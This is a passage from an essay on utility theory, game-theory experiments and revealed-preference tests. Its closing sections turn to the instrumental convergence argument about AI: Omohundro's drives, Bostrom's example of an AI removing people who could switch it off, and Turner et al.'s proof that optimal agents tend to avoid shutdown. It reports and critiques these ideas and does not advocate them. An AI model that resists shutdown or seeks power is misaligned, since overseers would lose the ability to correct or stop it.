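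Binmore's policy works for predicting what Alice will do, as long as someone knows enough about her to carry it out. But if she cooperates out of commitment, and we raise her payoff for cooperating until cooperating is her best choice, we can no longer tell from the payoff that she gave anything up. We would need other information to judge how well off she is, as with Nice and the smaller apple.

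### Turning dollars into payoffs

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. If Alice gets x dollars and Bob gets y, her utility is

U = x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0)

Here α is the weight she puts on having less than Bob (envy), and β is the weight she puts on having more (guilt). Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1 and no larger than α. A person with α = β = 0 cares only about her own money.

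If Bob cooperates, Alice can have 3 by cooperating or 5 − 5β by defecting, so she prefers to cooperate when

3 > 5 − 5β

which means that β is above 0.4. If Bob defects, she gets −5α by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she defects whatever her weights are. For example, if both players have α = β = 0.5, their utilities are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | −2.5, 2.5 |
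| Alice defects | 2.5, −2.5 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, like that of the two friends who want to meet. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so Alice's choice depends on what she expects Bob to do. If she has a guilt weight of 0.5 and thinks he will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 5.5p − 2.5 to her and defecting is worth 1.5p + 1, so she should cooperate only if p is above 0.875. If Bob's guilt weight is below 0.4, he will defect, and if Alice knows this, she will too. An observer who sees two people defect therefore can't conclude that both are selfish.

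Altruism changes the game in a different way. Jamison models people who care about one another's utility. In a simple case, each player's utility is her own payoff plus a share b of the other's utility, with b below 1. These payoffs are already a kind of utility, the utility a player would have if she didn't think about anyone else. Suppose here that they equal the dollars. Alice then ranks her options by her own dollars plus b times Bob's. If Bob cooperates, she prefers to cooperate when 3 + 3b > 5, or b > 2/3. If he defects, she prefers to cooperate when 5b > 1 + b, or b > 1/4. With b = 0.5 she wants to do the opposite of whatever Bob does, and with b = 0.8 she cooperates regardless. She does so even if Bob doesn't care about her at all, whereas a player who fits Fehr and Schmidt's formula never cooperates with a known defector.

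Depending on what Alice and Bob want, the same table of dollars can therefore be a Prisoner's Dilemma, a coordination game, a game in which each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does, or one in which cooperating is dominant.

### Caring about others, or following a habit

In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) accepts that people care about others and that most make small sacrifices for strangers, but doubts that formulas like Fehr and Schmidt's explain much of what people do when they first play a game. Fehr and Schmidt claimed to have set their weights using data from one game and then predicted behaviour in others. According to Binmore, the game theorist Avner Shaked showed that those data allowed only a range for each weight, so choosing particular values required further information. Binmore also studied ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to divide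 some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. In a version with two stages of bargaining, he found that no preferences that depended only on the two players' earnings fitted the results.

Binmore instead argues that people bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory. Most of our dealings are repeated, and we benefit from cooperating because people punish those who don't. A new player in a one-shot game does what usually works. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger offered members of the Orma, an East African people, a game in which they could contribute to a common fund, her assistants immediately recognised it as "the harambee game", after the village collections that pay for schools. In a real harambee the village puts pressure on people who don't contribute, but nobody applied that pressure in the game. Binmore thinks it is futile to invent a taste for generosity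 that would make the players' contributions optimal.

This explanation implies that people will stop cooperating as they get used to a game. In many experiments with common funds, about 90% of participants end up contributing nothing. That is strong evidence against a fixed desire to help regardless of what others do, but weaker evidence against Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which a player with a high guilt weight also stops cooperating once she learns that others aren't. Lehtinen adds that revealed preference can't decide between the explanations, since an unconscious habit is as much a psychological hypothesis as a dislike of inequality.

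### How often do people cooperate?

In 1995 David Sally combined 37 studies of social dilemmas and found an average cooperation rate of 47.4%. The rates ranged from 5% to 96.9%, partly because some experimenters let the players talk to each other first. Binmore says that a little over half of people cooperate the first time they play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Cooperation depends on how much money is at stake, though researchers disagree about which amounts matter most. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and compared two indices. Using the letters from the general Prisoner's Dilemma, but for money, these are

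risk = (P − S)/P and temptation = (T − R)/T

Risk is the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Temptation is the share of the highest payoff that she loses by cooperating with a cooperator. In Alice and Bob's game, risk is 100% and temptation is 40%. Mengel found that risk best explained how cooperation varied across one-shot games, while temptation best explained how it varied in games with a fixed number of rounds.

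*Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed Mengel's one-shot data, which also included games with a new partner each round. Only 36 of the 73 games satisfied 2R > T + S, meaning that mutual cooperation earns the pair the most money. Among those 36, the effect of risk was no longer statistically significant. The paper also reports two new experiments. In the first, 62 students played 15 games and learned the results only at the end. The second used both students and online workers, and its eight games were chosen so that each index varied while the others stayed the same. In the second experiment, cooperation fell as temptation rose, and increased with the gain from mutual cooperation. Risk had no significant effect in either experiment. These controlled experiments are better evidence than the comparison across studies,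 where instructions and procedures varied along with the money.

We might take the effect of temptation as a sign that cooperators care about others. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator when

β > (T − R)/(T − S)

and the right-hand side rises with T, so fewer people will have a large enough guilt weight. But people may also make fewer careless mistakes when mistakes cost more, and then cooperation would fall for that reason instead. Gächter and colleagues say plainly that their payoffs are amounts of money and that they make no claim about how these relate to utility. Cooperation rates alone can't tell us whether Alice made a mistake or was playing a different game.

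### Measuring what the players want

Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, tried to find out by measuring players' utilities separately from their play. In one experiment, 150 people at Ohio State University played five games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid $10 each for mutual cooperation and $5 each for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got $15 and the other player got $1. Healy used lotteries, as we did for the traveller and Bangkok, to measure participants' utilities for each outcome, meaning the amounts of money both players received. Participants also reported how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. At the end, Healy paid them for one randomly chosen decision, using a method that made it in their interest to answer honestly.

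Healy sorted people by what their reported utilities implied they should do. The table shows the choices of 144 people. Three others were indifferent between cooperating and defecting given their beliefs, and all three defected. The table leaves them out, but the percentages include them.

| Better for them if the partner cooperates | Better for them if the partner defects | Share of people | Cooperated | Defected |
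|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Defect | 68.0% | 18 | 79 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 19.7% | 18 | 11 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 2.7% | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 9.5% | 8 | 6 |

For about a third of the participants, the dollar table wasn't a Prisoner's Dilemma. The largest group among them wanted to match their partner's choice, as people with a high guilt weight would. But Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't account for the 14 people who preferred to cooperate whatever their partner did, or for the four who wanted to do the opposite of their partner, and altruism fits those patterns better.

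Of the 45 people who cooperated, 24 chose the best action given their reported utilities and beliefs. An observer who looked only at the money would have wrongly concluded that they were making a mistake. The other 21 acted against their reported utilities and beliefs. For 18 of these, the reported utilities made defecting dominant, meaning it was the better choice whatever they believed about their partner.

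Healy suggests that these people valued cooperating apart from the money it led to, which resembles Sen's commitment. That may be true of some of them, but it can't explain why six of the 14 people for whom cooperating was dominant defected. Some participants probably reported their utilities carelessly or chose without thinking, so we shouldn't count all 18 as principled cooperators.

Healy did not also measure how much people valued the act of cooperating. To give a participant a reason to answer honestly about that, an experimenter would sometimes have to make her cooperate and pay her the result. If her partner knew this, he would change his mind about what she was likely to do, which would change the game. Healy could therefore test only whether people maximised expected utility and cared about nothing except the two players' earnings.

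Healy's other experiments show how much one player's best move can depend on another's preferences. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a sum and end the game, or pass and let the total grow. If both care only about money, backward induction implies that the first player should take at once. Healy used one version in which passing risked $1 for a chance to gain $5. In 44% of the three-move stretches examined, players' reported utilities made passing the better choice whatever the other player did, and in the final round of the experiment nobody took in any of the first three turns. Even a selfish player does well to pass at first against such opponents. In another version, passing risked almost everything. The share of stretches in which passing was the better choice dropped to 9%, and 68% of first players took the money immediately.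 Backward induction thus predicted behavior quite well when the dollar payoffs came close to matching what people wanted.

### What an experiment can refute

An experimenter can decide who moves when and what each player earns, but not what the players want. *Testing game theory* (Weibull 2000) calls the part the experimenter controls a "game protocol" (a game form with material payoffs) and uses "game" only for a protocol together with the players' preferences. We therefore have to find out what Alice and Bob want before we can say whether a protocol like theirs is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

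Weibull's main example is a small ultimatum game. One player can offer to split $100 equally or to keep $90 and give the other $10. The second player can refuse the unequal split, and then neither gets anything. Early researchers predicted that the first player would offer $10 and the second would accept. This prediction assumes that the second player prefers $10 to nothing and acts on that preference. It also assumes that the first player believes this, prefers $90 to $50 and acts accordingly. When people offered half instead, the result showed only that at least one of these assumptions was false, though some experimenters announced that they had refuted the theory. The game has three possible outcomes, and each player can rank them in six ways without ties, so there are 36 possible games. If the second player would rather have nothing than accept $10 from someone who kept $90, and the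 first player knows it, the theory predicts the equal split. Hausman (2003), in *Rational belief and social interaction*, agrees that surprising results often show how hard game theory is to test, not that it is mistaken.

Weibull proposed that experimenters first identify players' preferences, then tell everyone the results and see whether they play as the theory predicts. In very simple games, Weibull expected that most people would. Healy describes a similar 2016 experiment in which Christoph Brunner and colleagues asked people to rank the outcomes of a game and showed the rankings to their opponents. Nash equilibrium became significantly more common, but rules based only on players' best or worst possible outcomes still predicted play better than equilibrium did. So a mismatch between money and preferences explains some of the failures of equilibrium, but not all. A less demanding method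 is to propose several utility functions and compare how well they fit players' choices. *Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners’ Dilemma* did this with six functions, using participants' stated beliefs about what others would do, and found clear differences in fit.

All these methods become harder to use if people care about how an outcome came about. In an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues, which Weibull discusses, people were more likely to reject the same unequal offer if the proposer could have made a fair one. In a version of Healy's Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moved first, all 20 second movers whose partner had defected also defected, while eight of the 12 whose partner had cooperated also cooperated. Those whose partner had defected also reported more selfish utilities. Healy suspects that many waited to see their partner's move before reporting their utilities.

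Weibull's solution is to attach payoffs to everything that happens in a game, not only to the money at the end. But a player's preferences may also depend on what the other player prefers. If Alice wants to be generous only to a generous Bob, and he feels the same about her, one protocol can correspond to two games, one in which both are generous and one in which both are selfish. A protocol may also correspond to no game at all. In Weibull's example, a younger sibling always wants to share the older one's ranking of the outcomes, and the older one always wants a different ranking, so no pair of rankings would satisfy them both.

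Guala (2005), in *Has Game Theory Been Refuted?*, thinks that game theory does make claims about behaviour and is false. In Guala's view, the familiar results on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ultimatum game didn't refute it, but more recent experiments did, and theorists can't explain all the newer results by refining the players' preferences. Reciprocity is one possible reason. To measure how someone values $10 for herself and $90 for another person, an experimenter has to offer her that division outside the game, where nobody has turned down the chance to treat her fairly. If her ranking depends on how the other person treated her, the measured utilities aren't the payoffs of the game. Weibull's broader definition of payoffs allows for such a ranking, but an experimenter would then have to ask her for it or infer it from how she plays. An experimenter who infers it from her play can't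 use the same play to test whether she acts on her preferences.

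## If any behaviour maximises some utility function, does utility explain anything?

An experimenter who infers Alice's payoffs from how she plays can always find some that fit, even without knowing anything else about her. The experimenter can assign utility 1 to whatever she did and 0 to every alternative, and she will have maximised her utility. This method works even for accidents, such as a man walking into a lamp post. It also works for a worker who accepts the longer shift on Monday and refuses the same terms on Tuesday, as long as accepting on Monday and accepting on Tuesday count as different options. Giving every option the same utility works too, because then no choice could be a mistake. If "people maximise utility" means only that some such function exists, it excludes no behaviour, and it is hard to see how it could explain any.

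Watching someone for longer doesn't by itself show whether she maximises utility. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, considers an observer who sees a person's actions one after another but knows nothing about her payoffs or beliefs. Any sequence of actions is then consistent with maximising expected utility over time. Uncertainty adds another way to explain the actions, because an apparent change of mind may be a response to news.

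### A deliberate tautology

The philosopher Don Ross admits the circularity but thinks it is harmless. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Game Theory*, he presents Samuelson's approach as a set of interdependent definitions. An agent is anything we can accurately describe as maximising a utility function, an action is a utility-maximising choice from a set of alternatives, and a utility function is what an agent maximises. Ross compares these to the tautologies at the foundations of other sciences, which are useful because they fix the terms of an inquiry. Two economists who accept the definitions will argue about what the worker maximises and what else she could have done, not whether she maximises utility. On this reading, game theory is a branch of mathematics that no observation could refute, though observations might persuade someone that it is little help in describing people.

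This seems right as a defence of the definitions, but it limits what utility can explain. If the worker maximises utility by definition, that can't be why she took the longer shift, any more than being unmarried is why someone is a bachelor. An explanation has to include something that could have been false. The definitions leave room for one such claim, that we can *accurately* describe this particular person as maximising a utility function. The 1-and-0 recipe lets us describe anybody that way, but if a single function of a certain kind has to cover many choices, some people won't fit.

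### Two purchases that no utility function fits

Suppose a woman buys only tea and coffee. One week a packet of tea costs $1 and a jar of coffee $2, and she buys two jars of coffee. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two packets of tea. She spends $4 each time.

Let u(t, c) be her utility from t packets of tea and c jars of coffee, and assume only that it rises with both. In the first week she could have bought two packets of tea and one jar of coffee for the same $4, so

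u(0, 2) ≥ u(2, 1) > u(2, 0)

In the second week she could have bought one packet of tea and two jars of coffee, so

u(2, 0) ≥ u(1, 2) > u(0, 2)

Together these imply that u(0, 2) is greater than itself, which is impossible, so no utility function that increases in both goods fits her purchases.

The economist Sydney Afriat worked out in 1967 exactly when this kind of refutation is possible. A purchase reveals a preference for one bundle over another if the buyer could have afforded the other at the time, and these comparisons can form chains. The data satisfy the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, if no chain leads from a bundle x to a bundle y that she bought when x would have cost strictly less. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give Afriat's theorem in its modern form. For any finite list of prices and purchases,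 these three statements are equivalent:

- Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits all the purchases.
- There are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each for every purchase, such that Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼpⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) for every pair of purchases i and j.
- The data satisfy GARP.

In the middle statement, pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) is how much more bundle i would have cost than bundle j at the prices of purchase j. We can read Uᵢ as the utility of bundle i and λⱼ as the utility of an extra dollar at purchase j. For the tea and coffee, the inequalities are

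U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂

because each week the other bundle would have been $2 cheaper. If we add them, U₁ and U₂ cancel, and what remains is 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. A computer can run the same check on hundreds of purchases.

The theorem gives "she maximises some utility function" definite content without saying what she wants. But it needs assumptions that the 1-and-0 recipe doesn't. The function must stay the same from week to week, its inputs must be quantities of goods, and more of each good must be better. If the woman judges quality by price, she may like coffee more when it costs $2, and then her purchases make sense. The prices must also make it possible for her to violate GARP. If both prices had doubled along with her spending, nothing she bought could have violated it.

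### How consistent are people?

Few people pass such a test perfectly, so economists usually measure how badly someone fails. Under the most common measure, also due to Afriat, a cheaper alternative counts only if it would have cost less than a fraction e of what the person spent. The person's score is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. For the woman with the tea and coffee it is 0.5, since the bundle she passed up cost half of what she paid. Economists usually take a score of 0.95 to mean that someone wasted up to 5% of their budget.

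Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 Dutch adults in an online experiment. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts at a rate of exchange that varied from round to round. A computer then picked one account at random, and participants earned the points in it. About 23% made no inconsistent choices, and 45% had consistency scores above 0.95. The average was 0.881. To see how easy the test was, they also simulated 25,000 people who chose at random, like the shoppers Becker imagined. All of the simulated people violated GARP, and their average score was 0.659. More than half the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated ones. The real participants' choices could easily have been much less consistent with the claim that people maximise some stable utility function.

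Younger participants and those with more income or education were more consistent. Men were also more consistent than women, but by only 2.4 percentage points. Choi and colleagues also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency went with 15 to 19% more household wealth, among people of similar income, education and family circumstances. They take this as evidence that the score reflects a general ability to make good decisions.

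But consistency is a low standard for a good decision. A participant who puts every point in the first account, whatever the rate of exchange, gets a perfect score because she maximises the utility function "points in the first account". Both accounts are equally likely to pay, so she could often have had the same chance of a larger prize by using the other one. Twenty-nine participants behaved almost exactly like this. When Choi and colleagues also scored people on whether they treated the two accounts alike, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

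Later experiments also show that the theory rules out more behaviour as the class of allowed utility functions narrows. In *Ever Since Allais* (2025), Dembo, Kariv and colleagues gave people 50 choices involving three equally likely accounts. Some increasing utility function fitted 16.1% of them perfectly, and 63.1% scored above 0.95 for consistency. When the function also had to respect first-order stochastic dominance, only 28.0% scored that high, and when it had to be an expected utility function, 16.1% did. Most participants departed further from having a consistent ranking and preferring better odds, conditions that nearly everyone accepts, than from the independence condition that Allais made famous. The follow-up, *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), left the odds unknown for two of the accounts. Of its 154 participants, 20 were perfectly consistent with some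 utility function and none with expected utility. Overall, people were about as consistent as when they knew the odds.

### Supermarkets are harder

Outside the laboratory, the results depend heavily on how researchers group purchases. Two earlier studies of grocery records found average scores of 0.97 and 0.99 after grouping items into broad categories and adding up each month's purchases, which left about two dozen observations per household. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, used the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households, item by item, and found an average of 0.51. They conclude that households waste about half of their day-to-day budgets.

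That is hard to believe as it stands. A household's records contain prices only for things it bought that day, so about 98% of the prices were missing, and Crawford and Pless filled them in with random draws from the prices recorded for the same item on other days. Their model also assumes that a household wants the same things every day. Someone who runs out of soap on Monday and bread on Tuesday will buy each when she needs it, even if soap is expensive on Monday and bread on Tuesday. She then violates GARP in the same way as the buyer of tea and coffee, though she has done nothing foolish. Crawford and Pless answer that households that reported more stress and money worries scored higher than others in similar circumstances, and that an artefact of the data wouldn't vary with people's feelings. This is some evidence that the scores reflect something about the people, but it doesn't show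 that the waste is anywhere near half.

It is also unclear whether experiments and supermarket purchases measure the same kind of consistency. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two years of purchases by 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain with the same customers' choices in an experiment much like the Dutch one. The customers' consistency in buying meat and vegetables was uncorrelated with their consistency in the experiment. Another group of customers had moderately similar consistency scores across three experimental tasks. The link with wealth in the Netherlands may be real, but these results make it less likely that a single general ability explains it.

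A high score may also mean only that the test was easy. Crawford and Tian calculate what share of the possible ways of spending a series of budgets would satisfy GARP. In their example with two budgets and two goods, the share is 82%, and a third good raises it to 95%. They prove that if the number of observations is fixed and prices vary enough, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. This is because a violation requires someone to concentrate her spending on particular goods at particular times, and most ways of dividing a budget among many goods put only a little into each. In simulations with prices that varied as much as in American grocery data, more than 95% of possible behaviour passed with 11 goods and ten observations. With 50 observations, it took 20 goods to reach that level.

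This comes close to the original charge that any behaviour maximises some utility function, even though the function must now be stable and increasing. Real shoppers don't spread their money evenly over everything in the shop, which may be why the Danish households could still score so badly with hundreds of products. But testing for utility maximisation with many goods requires a further assumption about preferences. One option is that goods fall into groups, so that how a person ranks different breakfasts doesn't depend on what soap she has. With 24 goods and ten observations, nearly all behaviour passes the test if there are no groups, but at most 7% passes if the goods fall into six groups of four.

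### The last apple

All of these tests assume that two jars of coffee are the same option in both weeks. Anyone who wants to maintain that the tea and coffee buyer maximises utility can deny this. They might argue that coffee is a treat at $2 a jar but not at $1, so she never faced the same options twice.

Sen's polite guest, who wouldn't take the last apple, shows why we can't simply forbid redescribing the options. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Binmore's new description of the options makes the guest's choices consistent, but the same method would make anyone's choices consistent.

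Broome has an example in which the method threatens to make even transitivity an empty requirement. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to run in a circle. The circle disappears if we count staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains as different options. He can then rank the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second.

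If Maurice may draw this distinction, it seems that anyone may draw a similar one, and then nobody's preferences can be circular. Filipović explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that Broome warned that rescuing the requirements of rationality this way can leave them with no content. Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice may be a good enough reason to distinguish Maurice's two ways of staying at home. If the only difference were that someone had mentioned Rome on a Tuesday, Maurice would have to be indifferent between them, and his preferences really would be circular.

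This makes transitivity a substantive constraint again, but someone now has to judge which preferences are rational. Broome concludes that this is a problem for moderate Humeans, who think that reason requires our preferences to fit together but doesn't tell us what to prefer. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) replies that decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the agent. On this view, decision theory doesn't cover whether the description is legitimate, so Broome has found a gap that needs a separate theory but has not refuted the Humeans.

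We may not need to settle this to predict and explain behaviour. It is enough to choose the description before seeing the choices it has to explain, and then apply it to other choices. If the guest leaves the last apple out of politeness, she should also leave the last biscuit, and she should be happy to finish the apples when she is alone in her own kitchen. If she does neither, the explanation is wrong. The explanation that coffee is a treat at $2 has to pass a similar test. Giving utility 1 to whatever the guest did implies nothing about biscuits. This rule is less demanding than Broome's, since it lets us distinguish outcomes for silly reasons as long as the person consistently acts on them. It doesn't tell us whether Maurice is rational, but economists who only want to predict where he will go on holiday don't need to know that.

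### Consistent people, unpredictable markets

In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that knowing everyone in an economy passes Afriat's test perfectly tells us very little about the economy as a whole. Their results are about excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want to have at given prices minus the amount they already own. In equilibrium, excess demand is zero for every good.

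When consumers are well-behaved, market excess demand has no jumps, depends only on relative prices, and always has a total value of zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu proved that it need not have any other properties. For any function of prices with these three properties, and any minimum price above zero, however small, there is an economy whose excess demand is exactly that function as long as all prices stay above the minimum. The economy needs no more consumers than goods, and every consumer has ordinary preferences.

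A change in prices also changes who is rich. If bread becomes more expensive, people who own a lot of it can afford more of everything and may keep more bread for themselves. Demand for bread can therefore rise with its price, then fall, then rise again, depending on who owns what and what they like. An economy may have many equilibria, and prices that rise whenever demand exceeds supply may never settle at any of them. Ruling this out requires assumptions about how tastes or wealth are distributed. Becker's crowd of random shoppers obeyed the law of demand because they had fixed incomes and spent a constant average share on each good, and neither of these follows from maximising utility.

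The theorem assumes we can observe only prices and market totals. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that if we can also observe each person's income or possessions, utility maximisation does rule out some combinations of equilibrium prices and possessions. So the problem arises partly because economists who study whole markets often lack data on individuals.

John Ledyard reached a similar conclusion about games in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium* (1986), finding that almost any behaviour could be an equilibrium of some game between players with private information. Ledyard proved that, for any strategies that are not dominated, we can transform each player's utility function so that these strategies form an equilibrium. The transformations change only the players' attitudes to risk, not how they rank the outcomes. An observer who knows only these rankings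 may therefore gain nothing by also assuming that the players are in equilibrium.

An observer can still rule out dominated strategies, so can still predict that Alice will defect if she ranks the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. To predict more, the observer needs to know something about the players' attitudes to risk, such as the limit on risk aversion that Gafarov and Salcedo calculate.

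### Holding tastes fixed

George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed a much stricter policy in a 1977 article, "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum". They thought economists too often explained behaviour by saying that people's tastes differ or have changed, which is easy to say about any behaviour and hard to check. They recommended treating tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person, and looking for the explanation in prices and incomes. They argued that economists would learn more by assuming this about tastes, but didn't claim to have proved it.

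Stigler and Becker explain many apparent changes in taste without assuming that tastes change. For instance, people who listen to a lot of classical music often come to want more of it. Stigler and Becker argue that people ultimately want musical appreciation, which they produce from time, recordings and skill. Listening builds the skill, so an experienced listener gets more appreciation from an hour than a beginner does. Because the same appreciation now takes her less time, she seeks more of it, though her tastes are the same as before. They explain habits in a similar way, by the time and other resources needed to find out about alternatives and learn to use them.

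The policy is a good remedy for Green and Shapiro's complaint that theorists change the assumed goals whenever a prediction fails. In the day-care experiment, someone who follows the policy can't just say that the fine changed what parents wanted. She has to ask what else changed for them, which leads to the suggestion that they learned how little the owner could do to them. We could test that explanation, for example by asking parents before and after the fine what they expected to happen if they were late.

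But the policy can become as empty as the practice it replaces. Nobody observes the price of musical appreciation. If we may assume whatever skill would fit a listener's behaviour, we have only moved the 1-and-0 recipe from her tastes to her abilities. We need separate evidence of the skill. For example, we could test whether practised listeners are better at telling performances apart, and whether people who gain the skill another way, perhaps by singing in a choir, also start buying more recordings.

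Assuming that different people have similar tastes is also much riskier than assuming that each person's tastes are stable. The Dutch participants faced the same kinds of choices under the same rules but differed widely in how much risk they took. In Healy's Prisoner's Dilemma, people reported very different utilities for the same sums of money. Accepting that people wanted different things is simpler than looking for hidden differences in their circumstances. Most of the reasoning about incentives doesn't require similar tastes. Afriat's test compares each person only with herself, and the proof about the rubbish charge does the same for each household.

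## Can anything be concluded about an agent whose goals are entirely unknown?

The results so far all rely on knowing something about the agent, such as what she bought last week or that she minds paying a charge. Suppose instead that we have never seen an agent choose and that it might want anything. According to an old line of thought, we can still expect it to want certain things, because they are useful whatever else it wants.

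### Means to any end

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as her present means of obtaining some future good, and counted riches, reputation and friends among its forms. A missionary and a gambler want different things, but both can use money. John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own aims in life. They can still choose because, whatever their aims, they will want what Rawls called primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds the same pattern in Kant. On a common reading, Kant argued that people with limited abilities will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, so they have a reason to want a world in which people help one another.

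Hobbes and Rawls were writing about human beings, who all need food and mostly live among others who accept money. Someone who has taken a vow of poverty has little use for a higher income, but we know from experience that such people are rare. We have no such experience of agents that might want anything. We can easily show that money is useful for some goals, but to show that it is useful for most, we need a way of counting goals, and there are infinitely many. Gallow (2024) proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each act over the other. "Most goals" therefore has no definite meaning until we decide how much weight to give each goal.

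### A direct train and a junction

Suppose a stranger at a station can take a direct train to Oxford or a train to a junction, where she can change for Leeds or York. She can't come back. We know nothing about her, so we draw a utility for each town independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible. Each town is then equally likely to be her favourite. The direct train is better for her only if her favourite is Oxford, so the junction train is better two times in three. With nine onward trains, it would be better nine times in ten. These odds are the same for any continuous distribution, because they depend only on which town has the highest utility.

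But the result depends on what we count as an outcome. If both onward trains go to the same town and she doesn't care which station she arrives at, there is only one outcome beyond the junction, and her chance of preferring the train to the junction falls to one half. We could also raise the chance that she prefers the direct train by listing every street in Oxford as a separate outcome.

The answer also depends on whether the utilities are related. In the table, each town's utility is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and Oxford's is independent of the others.

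| Assumption | Chance that the junction train is better |
|---|---|
| All three utilities are independent | 67% |
| Leeds and York always have the same utility | 50% |
| Leeds and York have the same utility half the time and are otherwise independent | 58% |
| York's utility is always 1 minus that of Leeds | 75% |
| All three are independent, but changing trains costs 0.2 | 47% |

If a correlation affected all three towns alike, the chance would stay at 67%, because each town would still be equally likely to be her favourite. In the last row, the extra option still has some value to her, but a moderate cost is enough to make the direct train the more likely choice.

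### The argument about artificial agents

Researchers who study AI risk have applied this reasoning to machines. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argued that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification, try to avoid being harmed, and try to acquire resources.

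The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2012. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources among these means. Even an agent that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi could use more computers, and might remove people who could switch it off. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares these means to fuel, which almost every driver needs at some point, whatever the destination.

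A thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, as both Gallow and Thorstad (2026) point out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Gallow could use a billion dollars but won't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Thorstad could use the money in a bank but wouldn't rob it, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. To predict that an agent will seek power, we need to know what else it cares about and what it would have to give up.

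### Counting rearranged rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines "most" without choosing a probability distribution. It takes any assignment of rewards to outcomes and considers every rearrangement of those rewards. If the stranger's utilities are 5, 2 and 1, we can assign them to the three towns in six ways, four of which favour the junction.

Whatever the three numbers are, at least as many assignments favour the junction as favour the direct train. If an assignment makes Oxford strictly the best town, swapping the utilities of Oxford and Leeds makes Leeds the best, so the new assignment favours the junction. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so each one that favours the direct train is matched with its own assignment that favours the junction.

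Turner and colleagues prove this for finite Markov decision processes, a much larger class of problems. In these, an agent moves between finitely many states, receives a reward that depends on its current state, and always takes the actions that earn the most reward in the long run. Suppose the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of all the futures after another, and the agent can reach the states concerned only through these two actions. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. If the agent cares only about its average reward over unlimited time, the copy only needs to cover the places where the agent could end up.

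Being switched off is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so most rearrangements of a reward function favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts can kill the player. Immediate death leads to one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other final states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive for now, though they note that most of these functions look nothing like the game's actual score.

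The paper also conjectures, but does not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. It acknowledges in a footnote that counting rearrangements equally may be wrong, since some may be more likely than others. Game designers, for example, don't assign scores to screens at random.

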